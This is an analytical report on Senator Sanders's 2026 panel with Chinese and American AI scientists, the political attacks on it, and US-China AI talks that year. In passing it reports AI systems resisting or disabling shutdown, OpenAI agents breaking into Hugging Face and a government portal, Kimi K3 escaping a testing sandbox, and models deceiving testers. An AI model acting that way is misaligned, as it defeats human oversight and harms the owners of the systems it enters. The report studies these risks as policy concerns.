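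Zeng doubted that anyone could ever prove an AI completely safe. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing had shown that some mathematical questions have no general method of solution, and he inferred that a proof of total safety might be impossible too. But Turing's result only rules out a single procedure that can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. It does not prevent anyone from proving that one particular program behaves as intended, which computer scientists do regularly. Zeng may still be right about today's large models, but for the simpler reason Krueger and Tegmark gave the same evening, that nobody understands well enough how these models work.

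Zeng also differed from them on where the danger comes from. Krueger feared that a system with slightly wrong goals would resist being shut down so that it could pursue them. Zeng called AI "a mirror". His institute had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a counterpart to each in human society, so he believed that AI had learned its bad behaviour from human data.

MIRI's memo quotes Zeng's remark that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants, and presents it as a warning. When Sanders read a similar passage aloud and asked what he had meant, Zeng replied that he disagreed with Krueger's dark view of the future. He said people could learn to treat weaker species with more compassion and then teach AI to do the same. He was still worried, but MIRI's quotation does not include his hope for a kinder superintelligence.

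Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reported that all four panellists agreed that warnings like Hinton's were not overstated. The transcript does not support this for Xue. Sanders never asked him that question, and asked instead whether the international community had dealt effectively with the threat. Xue replied that its efforts were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". He blamed uncertainty about the risks, regulation that moves more slowly than technology, and geopolitics. Someone who thought extinction far-fetched could have given all of Xue's answers that evening. His signature on the Beijing red lines is better evidence of what he fears.

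Xue addressed the race more directly, saying he wanted to change "the inaccurate narrative that U.S. and China are engaged in an AI race". He said the leading companies were American and Chinese for now, but a disruptive innovation could change that, so the real contest was a global one to build the best model that was also safe and reliable. He did not deny that the two governments were rivals, but he thought they needed "safe zones" where their interests overlapped, and suggested joint work on safety standards, technology and protocols.

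This is a weak reply to the race argument. If the race is global, more countries have to hold back before restraint is safe for any of them, which makes an agreement harder to reach. Xue's suggestion of joint safety standards is more useful, because rivals can want reliable tests without trusting each other. But they could share standards and still build ever more powerful models.

When Sanders asked what China was doing to regulate AI, Xue gave a mostly favourable description. He said China had laws on data and personal information, rules for generative AI, and voluntary commitments by companies, and that it preferred to avoid heavy punishment except where there was a clear danger to the public. He also said the system "still has weaknesses and problems here and there". He did not mention any rule that would stop a Chinese company from building superintelligence.

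Sanders did not ask either man whether China would accept a ban on superintelligence if the United States did, or what they had advised their own government. Their evidence on these questions could have mattered most to someone who believes the race argument. They might have declined to answer, but the audience would still have learned something about how freely they could speak.

Some of the exchange was probably prepared. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), a written version from I-AIIG, the Tsinghua University institute that Xue heads, includes a question from Sanders about geopolitical rivalry as "the big elephant in the room". Sanders does not ask it in the transcript, but the answer printed below it closely matches what Xue said live. Preparation is normal for an event in a foreign language and does not show that anyone else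 wrote the answers.

### How Sanders and Tegmark used their presence

Sanders introduced Xue as the chair and Zeng as a member of China's national expert committee on AI governance. As moderator, he passed them questions with phrases such as "Let me go back to China" and "Anybody in China want to jump in". He presumably meant only their location, but the phrasing could easily make two scientists speaking for themselves seem to speak for China. It also made it easier for critics to treat them as envoys.

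He compared the situation to the late Cold War, when Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated over nuclear weapons despite their mutual suspicion, and argued that losing control of AI would be bad for both countries. On 11 May, shortly before President Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, Sanders issued *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. In it he recalled that the American and Chinese scientists had warned him that the world was "woefully unprepared", and he asked the two leaders to let scientists develop red lines and to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. Zeng had said at the panel that superintelligence should be stopped for now, but neither he nor Xue had proposed a treaty there, and Sanders presented that step as his own view.

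Tegmark relied much less on the Chinese speakers. He argued that whichever country built superintelligence first would simply lose control of the Earth to it. The American government does not want to be overthrown, and he suspected that the Chinese government does not either, so both have a reason to stop even if they distrust each other. He compared this to nuclear deterrence, which did not require trust because both sides knew that an attack would be suicidal.

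The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because everyone could see what a nuclear weapon did to a city, but nobody has seen a superintelligence escape. A government that expects to control its own superintelligence will consider it a prize, even though Tegmark considers building it suicide. His argument therefore depends on Chinese leaders sharing his view of the danger. He offered only a suspicion that they do, although two people who advise the Chinese government on AI were on the screen in front of him.

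Krueger said that when he called for a slowdown, "what about China?" was one of the two most common replies. He said the US government had never gone to Beijing to explain that AI might kill everyone and propose stopping it. If he is right, Washington does not know how Beijing would respond.

### What the critics objected to

Several of the best-known attacks came before anyone on the panel had spoken, so they could only be about who had been invited. Responsible Statecraft reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". This claim is about who should write the rules, and it would apply equally to a British or Canadian scientist. It has no bearing on whether Zeng was right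 about superintelligence or whether Beijing would accept limits.

Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News (2026) that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought they were overstated. He objected to partnering with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" to discuss them. He treated an invitation to two academics as a partnership with the Party, which assumes that they represent it.

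Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, gave a more specific reason. He wrote that Tsinghua had direct ties to the Party, and that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had already moved to Singapore. According to Harrigan, Beijing had also restricted the founders from leaving China during the review. He complained that Sanders wanted to give "them" a say in how America handled the same technology. The Manus case is evidence that the Chinese state is protective of its AI industry and might resist limits on it. But Harrigan did not suggest that Xue or Zeng took part in that decision, and he used "them" for both the two professors and the officials who made it.

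The investor Marc Andreessen also criticised Sanders for including scientists from China, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), which does not give his reasons.

The Washington Post published its editorial the next day, under the headline "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". According to *人工智能安全亟待列入中美峰會議程*, an editorial from Hong Kong's China Review News Agency that defends Sanders against the Post, the paper accused him of being as naive as he had been in the Cold War, and of playing into Beijing's hands by trying to obstruct American AI. Pekingnology quotes the Post as writing that the two Chinese academics had "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". The transcript gives this claim little support. Xue listed UN mechanisms among efforts he considered inadequate, and Zeng recalled that he had once briefed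 the Security Council, but neither argued that the United Nations should take charge.

The most developed argument against trusting China was Butler's *Bernie the Dupe*, in the opinion section of The Wall Street Journal. Butler wrote that the Party uses advanced technology to repress minorities and watch everyone else, and that it wants to displace the United States as the leading power. He accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union had limited nuclear weapons to some extent, but said that the Soviets often broke their agreements and that only American force made them comply. Butler did not discuss what Zeng or Xue had said. His point about cheating would matter even if both men were sincere, because they could not make their government keep a treaty. It is a good argument for requiring inspections, which the IDAIS signatories also wanted, but a weaker one for refusing to talk.

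Many of the critics were also attacking a bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed in March, which would ban new AI data centres until Congress passed wider regulation. Fox News reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the idea "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge. The race argument is an objection to unilateral restraint, so it applies to a ban in America alone but not to a treaty with China. A person could therefore consistently oppose the bill and favour the treaty. Sanders supported both, and his critics seldom distinguished between them.

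Some of the criticism came from people with a commercial interest. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, wrote that Sanders had let "2 members of CCP-controlled organizations" join his "anti innovation party". NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* traces the group's backing to a political fund supported by OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen's investment firm. According to NonZero, accusations of disloyalty help such donors by discouraging both international agreements and national regulation. This backing is a reason to check what Leamer says about the two institutions, just as Zeng's and Xue's employers are a reason to be cautious about what they say, but neither settles whether the claims are true.

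### Sanders's replies and the summit

Before the event began, Sanders answered the criticism by telling reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with leading Chinese ones. He accepted that the two countries were competing but said they could still cooperate to keep AI from threatening humanity. The next day he wrote that he did not understand how anyone could ignore warnings that AI might operate "independently of human control", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*. On 4 May, according to China Review News Agency, he asked whether people shouldn't do everything possible to prevent even a 10% chance of destruction.

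The comparison with Trump is a good answer to Sobolik, who objected to discussing the subject with the Party at all, but a weaker one to Bessent, who was complaining about foreigners advising Americans on domestic rules. A president negotiating with Xi, by contrast, speaks for the United States and can reject whatever Xi proposes. Sanders could have replied to Bessent that Congress hears foreign experts without having to follow their advice.

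Events soon gave him some support. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua, that Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI. Xiao Qian, one of the writers, is also the last person quoted in MIRI's memo. Her centre had already held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019.

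The agreement shows that talks with China about AI were realistic and that the Trump administration itself was willing to hold them. Sanders can hardly credit his panel for the agreement, since he told the audience that a newspaper had reported the week before that AI might be on the summit's agenda. An agreement to talk also doesn't show that China would accept a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* reported that Sanders was still urging Trump to negotiate one in September.

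### Whether the two men speak for the Chinese state

Many of these critics say that Xue and Zeng serve the Chinese state. Dossier, a partisan newsletter, makes this argument at greatest length in *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers*, which describes the two as "state-aligned figures" who are "not independent academics offering disinterested wisdom" and argues that only China would benefit from an American slowdown. Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* calls Xue and Zeng top officials tied to the science ministry.

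Xue and Zeng both have ties to the Chinese state, and neither hid them. At the panel, Xue said that he and Zeng had worked together on the expert committee that developed China's governance principles. The science ministry backs that committee. Xue is dean of two institutions at Tsinghua, a public university, and Sanders introduced him as a senior fellow at Brookings. Zeng runs his Beijing institute and, according to Sanders, served on the UN's advisory body on AI. Fox News cites an interview in which one of them, apparently Zeng, described himself as "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees".

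Xue and Zeng hold advisory positions. They help write principles that ministries may or may not adopt, and nothing in the critics' descriptions suggests that either can issue a regulation or negotiate for China. "Officials" is therefore too strong, and "czars" much too strong. But Zeng overstated the panellists' independence when he told the audience that scientists needed "a very independent role" and offered the four of them as examples. A scientist who wants to keep his seat on a government committee has reasons to be careful. An American scientist who advises a federal agency has some of the same reasons, though he risks much less by criticising the government in public.

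Their positions probably affect what they leave out more than what they say. Neither man criticised the Party's use of AI for surveillance, and nobody should expect him to, so their silence on that subject is almost no evidence of what they think. Their remarks about superintelligence are better evidence, because the two men could have talked about fake news and children's safety for 75 minutes without upsetting anyone in Beijing.

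Xue's and Zeng's remarks give little support to a stronger version of the charge, that Beijing uses such scientists to slow America down. They barely asked America to slow down, and neither mentioned the ban on data centres. Xue asked for joint standards and help for poorer countries. Zeng opposed superintelligence for now but said he was not against powerful AI, and he disagreed with the gloomiest American on the panel. Krueger made the most drastic demands. A skeptic could reply that a clever campaign would leave the demands to Americans and supply only the worried Chinese professor. That is possible, but then nothing Zeng said could count against the theory, and the skeptic would need other evidence for it, such as instructions from Beijing.

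The two men's remarks also didn't seem coordinated. Xue's defence of Chinese regulation could have come from a government spokesman. Zeng talked about ants, Gödel and the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, and hoped for a "super altruistic" machine. A propaganda office seems unlikely to have written Zeng's remarks for a Senate audience.

### Agents of the state, or professors whom nobody heeds

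Skeptics have also dismissed scientists like these for having no influence on the Party, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that they speak for it. If Zeng speaks only for himself, Americans may learn little from his warning about what Chinese leaders think, but they have no reason to treat it as enemy propaganda. If he is delivering a message from the state, the warning is weak evidence of his own opinion but good evidence of what the state wants Americans to hear. In its headline, Townhall described Zeng as one of China's "AI czars". If that were true, Townhall should have treated it as important news that one of the people in charge of Chinese AI had told an American senator that building superintelligence was dangerous and should stop.

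Both claims can be true. Zeng and Xue could carry the Party's message without shaping it, just as an ambassador's press officer speaks for his government without influencing its policy. But a skeptic who holds both claims cannot conclude that their words reveal nothing about the Party unless he also argues that the message is meant to mislead.

How likely deception has to be depends on what one would conclude otherwise. Take again the official who puts the probability that China would accept limits at 20%, and suppose this is also the right figure if the two men speak only for themselves. Let it be 40% if they carry a message that the leadership means, and 10% if they carry one meant to deceive. If *d* is the probability that a message from the state is deceptive, then an official who becomes certain that they are messengers should put the probability at

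0.4 × (1 − *d*) + 0.1 × *d* = 0.4 − 0.3*d*

This estimate is below 20% only if *d* is more than two thirds. If honest and deceptive messages are equally likely, it rises to 25%, so learning that Zeng and Xue work for the state would make the official slightly more hopeful. All the figures are invented, and a reader who would assign an honest message less than 40% needs less suspicion to conclude that the official should become less hopeful. But the critics went from "they work for Beijing" to "ignore them" without this step.

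China has a motive to deceive, since it would gain if America slowed down alone. But if the danger is real, China would also gain from a limit on both countries, so a Chinese government that was truly worried would send much the same message. The motive alone therefore doesn't show whether the warnings are sincere. What Chinese authorities say and do at home is better evidence. TC260's frameworks contain similar warnings about losing control, which makes it less likely that the message is meant only to influence Americans, though up to 2025 the binding rules dealt mostly with content.

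The China Review News Agency editorial suggests a third possibility, in which the message is honest but promises less than Sanders hoped. It defends his call for cooperation and calls for AI safety to be on the summit's agenda. But it also describes AI as a field of competition in which neither great power will let up, and says cooperation on core technology would be very difficult. One Hong Kong editorial cannot establish what the leadership thinks. But if Beijing's position is similar, it would welcome talks on preventing accidents and misunderstandings while refusing to slow down, and Xue's "safe zones" would describe that position fairly well.

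If Washington suspects that Beijing is bluffing, it could propose a specific limit with inspections and see whether Beijing agrees. By Krueger's account, it had never tried this. A refusal would greatly strengthen the race argument. Butler's Soviet examples show why a signature alone would not be enough, since the real test would be whether China let inspectors into a data centre. But a proposal commits America to nothing until China accepts it, so Washington would risk little by making one.

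### Whether a Chinese witness persuades Americans

People who cite Chinese scientists assume that a warning from an unexpected source is more convincing. The reaction to the panel suggests that such a warning can also have the opposite effect. An American who thought nobody in China worried about AI might find Zeng persuasive, while one who already suspected Sanders of weakness towards communist countries might take Zeng's presence as proof. The attacks are not good evidence of which effect is larger among the public, because most of the critics already opposed slowing AI down.

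In his Wall Street Journal article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good and 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate it. Tegmark told the panel that 95% of Americans opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. These figures suggest that many Americans are open to a warning about AI, but they do not show whether people would be more or less willing to accept one from Beijing, or whether they would still support regulation if told that China would not follow.

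An experiment could measure this directly. Researchers would show similar groups of Americans the same warning about superintelligence, but tell one group that an American professor wrote it, another that a Chinese professor did, and a third that the two wrote it together. They would then ask separately whether AI is dangerous, whether China would accept limits and whether the United States should negotiate. A Chinese name could make people more confident that China cares about the danger but less willing to support the policy attached to it. Some groups should also read that the Chinese professor advises his government, because critics in Washington focused on that fact.

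In a comment to Axios, the Alliance for Secure AI, which promotes AI safety to conservative audiences, welcomed neither the panel nor its critics. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, said that the US government must talk to China about AI "from a position of strength" and that the Chinese Communist Party was "obviously" an adversary. This position lets conservatives support talks without trusting anyone in Beijing, and it doesn't rely on Chinese scientists.

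## The 2026 proposals to slow AI and China's response

At Sanders's panel in April 2026, David Krueger complained that the US government had never gone to Beijing to propose stopping dangerous AI. By early December it still had not. But in July and September, some of the people who build AI in America publicly asked for a slower pace. Chinese officials, scientists and executives reacted mostly with suspicion, although Chinese scientists' signatures on warnings about AI might have suggested that China would accept limits. Beijing did quickly agree to a much more modest proposal from the US government.

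### What the proposals asked of China

In late July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to help "pace" the industry. They had just learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hajdari (2026) correctly wrote in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that Beijing had "so far shown no sign of wanting to" slow down, but the employees had addressed their request to Washington.

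Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate their pace, and countries to cooperate. Only the last of these required anything from China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for slower work on the most advanced models, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026).

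President Trump rejected the idea within days. On 14 September he compared the warnings to a "global warming scam", Rediff reported. Even if China's leaders had then accepted Amodei's plan, the American government would not have made an agreement with them.

### Xi's speech and the new organisation in Shanghai

Xi Jinping was the most senior Chinese official to speak about AI that summer. He addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, before the employees published their letter, so he was not replying to the Americans. He said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that authorities should watch its intrinsic and derivative risks, as NDTV reported. Roughly, intrinsic risks are faults in the technology itself, and derivative risks are harms from its use.

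At the same conference, Xi urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. This is in tension with human control, since nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. Either Xi means something weaker by control than being able to withdraw a dangerous system, or he doesn't expect open models to become that dangerous.

Xi also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai with staff from Chinese ministries. Hajdari reports that 29 countries signed the founding document, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia but no major Western democracy. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

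Setting up such a body takes far more money and diplomacy than signing a letter. But Xi promised its members training and a greater say in setting the rules, and any limit on the most advanced models would need the consent of the United States, which did not join. The organisation is not evidence of indifference either, because foreign AI safety institutes had earlier formed a network without China, and Chinese leaders might well have wanted their own body however worried they were.

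### What the ministries and state newspapers said

On 15 September, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the American warnings. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said of AI that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He did not dispute the danger or endorse slower development. "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own," he said, and he wanted the United Nations to play the main role.

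A government that wanted to avoid binding limits could have given the same answer, because negotiations among all the UN's members tend to take years. Still, unlike Trump the day before, Guo did not call the warnings nonsense.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more concerned about American AI. He wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. That concern gives him a reason to want limits on American hacking tools, but at least as good a reason to want Chinese tools that match them. Sun Lei, a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid an arms race. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said China was speeding up research for a broader AI law. China could do both without slowing its development of commercial models.

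Amodei's idea of placing evaluators inside companies had no Chinese counterpart. According to NDTV, China's standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. But a developer that chooses its own assessor has more control over what the assessor sees.

*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that others in Beijing were openly hostile, dismissing some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and seeing the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. China Daily wrote of a "coordinated play", and the Global Times of a "Cold War playbook". Editorials in state newspapers commit the government to less than a spokesman's statement does, but their editors are unlikely to have attacked the proposals if the leadership had been about to support them.

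Together, the officials' statements modestly support the claim that Chinese leaders worry about losing control of AI. The support is modest because most of the officials were repeating an established position, Xi having endorsed human control in 2023. But they kept repeating it after it had become inconvenient, when it strengthened the case of the Americans asking for a slower pace. A government that thought the danger imaginary could have rebuffed those Americans more easily by saying so.

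### Executives and scientists

Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, which makes AI chips, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the kind of risk that American companies were debating, according to Thorbecke, who cites Reuters. Xu said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", but he also acknowledged the need for balance.

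Xu's reasoning is bad advice for a danger that might arrive suddenly, though it would be sensible for one that grows slowly and gives plenty of warning. He may also have been wrong about the facts. Kimi K3 had already got past a British testing sandbox, and Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many Westerners underestimate how far Chinese work on self-improving AI has come, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

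The remark still matters as evidence because Xu helps to run one of China's most important technology companies. He did not deny the risks, but he thought Chinese companies were not yet advanced enough to face them and should catch up, which is the opposite of what readers of the joint statements might have hoped for. If other executives agree with him, the companies subject to any limit are likely to resist it.

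Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had never signed an IDAIS statement. In 2026 he co-wrote a DeepSeek paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy", Thorbecke reports. This shows that the company's leadership knows about the problem. But engineers routinely describe the faults of their systems in technical papers, and an agent can be untrustworthy because it deletes the wrong file. The paper is therefore much weaker evidence that Liang worries about catastrophe than his signature on the Beijing red lines would have been.

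None of the Chinese scientists who signed the earlier statements seems to have publicly backed or criticised the July letter or Amodei's essay. They continued to discuss the risks, as in Andrew Yao's remarks in July and Zeng Yi's report in November. Z.ai slowed down slightly in practice by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, but it did not present this as a response to the Americans.

The scientists' silence on the proposals is weak evidence for or against the claim that some leading Chinese scientists are worried about AI. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had already signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which goes well beyond asking for a slower pace, so endorsing Amodei would have revealed little new about their beliefs. It would also have been risky, since state newspapers were attacking the idea as an American manoeuvre. Scientists therefore had reason to keep quiet whether or not they were worried.

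Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had criticised American policy before either proposal appeared, and her criticisms help to explain how the proposals were received. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, published in May, Xiao (2026) complained that talk of "winning the AI race" dominated many policy discussions in the United States. She thought this made cooperation on safety politically difficult just when both countries needed it. But she wrote that many experts on both sides had similar concerns, and that their unofficial talks covered loss of control. She wanted the two governments to communicate about major AI incidents and discuss safety testing, but she did not ask either country to slow down.

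### Two readings of Chinese skepticism

Lily Kuo of The New York Times described Chinese skepticism about AI doom in an article that The Straits Times reprinted as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). Silicon Valley fears an AI that nobody can stop, but in Beijing, she wrote, the response could be to "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout and haul in those responsible". According to the summary printed with the article, China relies on strict government control, and its culture sees AI as part of nature rather than as a destructive force.

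Confidence in the state's power could make officials less afraid. That confidence would be justified if the rogue system were running in a single company data centre that the police could visit. It would be much less justified if copies of the model's weights were on computers abroad, or if the system had deceived its testers and nobody yet knew it needed to be shut down. The government's own safety framework acknowledges this problem, citing reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts.

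The cultural explanation is harder to accept. Yao, Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin come from the same culture as the skeptics, so culture can't explain why the two groups differ.

By contrast, Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently. Much of his work depends on common ground between the two countries, which gives him a reason to emphasise it, but he also knows more of the people involved than almost any foreign correspondent.

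Both can be right, because Kuo was describing a general mood and Tse was describing experts. The difference in ranking matters because an official who puts loss of control fifth, behind fraud, cyberattacks, unemployment and political unrest, will pay for monitoring and emergency plans but probably won't give up economic growth to prevent it. So even on Tse's more hopeful reading, experts' agreement about which dangers exist gives little reason to expect China to accept a slowdown.

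### Why distrust is different from indifference

A Western reader who sees only a refusal can easily mistake distrust of a proposal for indifference to the risk, or the reverse. Someone may refuse because they think the risk is small or unreal, or they may think it is large but suspect the person proposing a remedy of wanting something else.

Chinese officials had grounds for distrust. On 16 July Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, had told American diplomats to promote American AI products and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and resources, according to a Reuters report that Hajdari cites. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the AI talks, said in October that "we cannot lose our lead to the Chinese". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a trade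 economist in Beijing, who thought the Americans wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping their technological advantage. His analysis accepts that there are risks to manage.

A slowdown would also affect the two countries differently. If America is eight months ahead when both countries stop, it keeps that lead for as long as the pause lasts. China might welcome this if it expected to fall further behind, but would be giving up parity if it expected to catch up. The second case fits 2026 better. Stanford University's AI Index, as Hajdari reports it, shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrinking from more than 1,300 points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, and that this complicated any talks.

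Unlike a pause, a limit on capability lets the country that is behind narrow the gap. If both countries agree never to build a system that can copy itself without human help, the country that is behind can keep improving its models until they approach that line. The Beijing red lines were limits of this kind, so a Chinese official who feared AI and distrusted America could consistently reject Amodei's slowdown and support the red lines. The red lines would be convenient for China, which may make skeptics suspicious, but the Western scientists who signed them had no such interest, and a limit that is convenient for one side can still prevent a catastrophe.

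A distrustful government should become more willing to accept limits as the terms improve, for instance if inspectors visit American data centres as well as Chinese ones, while an indifferent one will refuse any costly limit, however fair. Nobody has offered China such terms to test this, so the evidence for distrust comes from what officials and scholars say, and they could be using it as an excuse. But distrust better explains why the government keeps warning its own companies about AI escaping control while rejecting foreigners' advice to slow down.

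A distrustful China builds AI just as quickly as an indifferent one, so the distinction offers Western policymakers little comfort in the short run, but it does change what they should do next. More evidence that AI is dangerous might persuade an indifferent government, whereas a distrustful one needs proof that the other side will also be bound by any limits.

### The AI dialogue, from New York to Shenzhen

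While Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, his officials were discussing AI with China. On 20 September Bessent proposed in Manhattan that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Stan reports that the two men also discussed rogue AI agents and the danger that non-state actors could use AI for hacking or biological attacks, the main subject of the IDAIS declaration in London.

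China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Placing AI under trade was practical, since the negotiators already knew each other. It also put economic officials in charge, who would naturally think first about tariffs and chips.

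Xi and Trump then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name did not mean that the governments had agreed to discuss AI that outperforms humans at everything. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue", as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes, and otherwise described the outcome in similar terms.

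Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that talking to Washington was an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone. But he again asked for a central role for the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. At about the same time, Trump said he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He added that "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

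The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". He gave no details, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called the plan a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. At the APEC summit that week, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, he also repeated that whoever won super intelligence would win.

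Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account was more general than Bessent's.

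| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Agreed in September | A channel for AI incidents; talks on risks and benefits | The same |
| Wider framework | A bilateral arrangement; Trump opposes "globalist regulation" | Part of stable relations; the UN should have a central role |
| Military AI, November | Humans always involved; no autonomous AI for major military actions | No specific restrictions mentioned |
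| Other results in November | "Joint guardrails", without details | The two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

Xi may have agreed with a general remark of Trump's that Bessent then reported as a rule, in which case the two sides' accounts of military AI could differ without either side lying. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article, asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the overall operation. If only the operation needed approval, one officer's signature could cover many automated attacks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

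The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. Neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December. Meanwhile, Washington had added restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad, and the two countries were quarrelling about business regulations. Sky News Arabia (2026) reported that Trump and Xi would meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

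### What the incident channel can do

The channel is the most concrete thing the two governments agreed on. According to Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, they might need it if AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure by accident, as OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government portal. Washington would then have to convince Beijing that the intrusion was not deliberate, and a phone call in the first hour could prevent retaliation.

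The hotline will work only if each government learns of incidents in its own country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. That would create a small part of the reporting system that the Venice signatories had asked for. But officials didn't necessarily take the idea from the scientists, because governments have used hotlines since the Cold War.

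A crisis line also helps only if the other side answers. Thorbecke recalls that during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on one, and Beijing declined the call.

Fear of accidental war or of hackers is enough reason for a government to want such a channel, even if it does not believe in AI catastrophe. The channel also does not restrict what either country builds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by The Straits Times, thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

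### Whether China rejected restraint

During these months, skeptics gained a new reason to discount the scientists' statements. They argue that the scientists had been signing statements for years, yet China responded with accusations when prominent Americans proposed slowing down. In their view, this shows that the signatures were no guide to how China would respond to an offer of restraint.

The objection is partly right, because Chinese leaders could have embarrassed Washington by offering to match any American slowdown, and they did not. The offer would have carried little risk while Trump was certain to refuse it, so a leadership eager for mutual limits would have been tempted to make it. Such a leadership might still have held back for fear that Trump would change his mind and hold it to terms it had not studied, or to avoid seeming to take instructions from an American company.

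No government proposed a limit, so China did not refuse one. A letter from employees to their own government and an essay by a chief executive were not offers that Beijing could accept. The only formal American proposal that autumn was the alert system, and China agreed to it in less than a week. If either government rejected restraint in September 2026, it was the American one, whose president called the warnings a scam and said he did not want a safety deal.

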